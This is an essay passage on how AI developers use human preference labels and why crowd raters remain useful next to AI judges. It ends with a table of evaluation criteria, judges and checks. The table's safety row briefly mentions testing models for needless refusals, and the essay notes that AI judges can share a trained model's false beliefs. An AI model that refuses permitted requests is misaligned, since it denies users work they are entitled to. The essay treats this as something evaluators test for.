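Two of the largest developers still use human preferences, according to their recent documents, which give few details. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as in its June card, Anthropic says it hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In an undated notice about training, the company says human reviewers evaluate several answers to a prompt on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The notice also mentions Constitutional AI, so Anthropic uses both human and AI feedback.

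Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data among the material used after the model's initial training. Google (2026) repeats this in a July training-data summary for the EU. Neither passage identifies the people who gave the preferences or what they compared.

OpenAI's position on preference labels is less clear. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data from vendors, experienced professionals doing realistic office work, users of ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI's own models, but doesn't mention preference labels. The training description in the GPT-6 Astra card covers reinforcement learning for reasoning but doesn't mention them either.

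The lack of any mention of preference labels isn't evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, because broad data categories can include them. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, uses a questionnaire that counts people's preferences between AI answers as both human-made and model-generated data. Data from a vendor could also include preference labels.

None of these statements gives the number of labels, the workers' qualifications, or how much the labels affect the finished model compared with AI feedback and automatic checks. They do show that Anthropic and Google have recently used human preferences, and that Anthropic gets some of them from workers on outside platforms, but not that these labels are as central as they were to InstructGPT in 2022.

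### The case for keeping crowd raters

Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on those users' preferences. Their examples are deciding what counts as toxic and choosing the main points of a meeting for a summary. If people who attended the meeting say the summary left out what mattered to them, an expert on meetings can't overrule them.

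The same applies to clarity and offence. A reader who finds a sentence confusing is direct evidence that it confuses readers like them. An AI judge can only predict the reaction, and it may predict the majority's when a developer needs to know a minority's. Kraus and Kroll give the example of labelling opinionated religious speech. They expect people to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual, but to disagree about a sympathetic remark that ends "Bless them!", partly depending on where they live and who they are.

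Crowd raters can also catch mistakes that an AI judge shares with the model being trained. This can make them more useful than a second, similar AI judge, even if they catch fewer errors overall. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. An AI judge built from similar data catches 70 and misses the other 30 because both models learned the same false information. A second judge of the same kind might catch none of those 30, while crowd workers who notice only 40% of errors would catch about 12.

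Whether crowd workers resemble users and judge independently of AI depends on how the developer recruits and checks them. A small group of young graduates doesn't resemble most users, and workers who secretly use AI aren't independent of it. Resembling users doesn't help workers judge accuracy, since users can also believe a confident false answer. AI judges already do better than crowd workers on grammar, as GPT-4 did in Wu and Aji's experiment.

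The strongest reason to keep crowd raters is therefore to learn how people react to an answer. If AI judges make most of the comparisons, a random sample of human comparisons still shows when the judges' choices begin to differ from users' choices. The table shows how this applies to each criterion.

| Criterion | Suitable judge | Format | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, when software can verify the answer | Automatic tests | Pass or fail for each answer | Keep some tests out of training and read a sample of passes |
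| Accuracy, everyday facts | Crowd workers with search results and quotes | Check each answer's claims, then compare | Plant confident false answers |
| Accuracy, specialist subjects | Experts with sources and time | Check each answer's claims, then compare | Have a second expert label a sample |
| Faithfulness to a source text | AI judge, with crowd workers checking the passages it quotes | Check each claim against the source, then compare | Change names, dates and numbers in correct answers |
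| Specific requirements of a prompt | AI judge with a rubric that an expert has reviewed | Yes or no for factual requirements, comparison for matters of preference | Swap the order and look for faults outside the rubric |
| Grammar and spelling | AI judge | Mark errors in each answer | Plant language mistakes |
| Clarity and naturalness | Crowd workers who resemble the intended readers | Pairwise comparison with ties | Repeat some pairs and include padded copies |
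| Dangerous help and privacy | Trained raters or an AI judge, following a written policy | Safe or unsafe for each answer, then compare | Have experts recheck a sample and test for needless refusals |
| Offence | A broad panel that includes the people most affected | Individual ratings, with every label kept | Compare groups and repeat some items |
| Overall preference | People who resemble the users | Pairwise comparison with strength | Randomise the order, record length and test accuracy separately |
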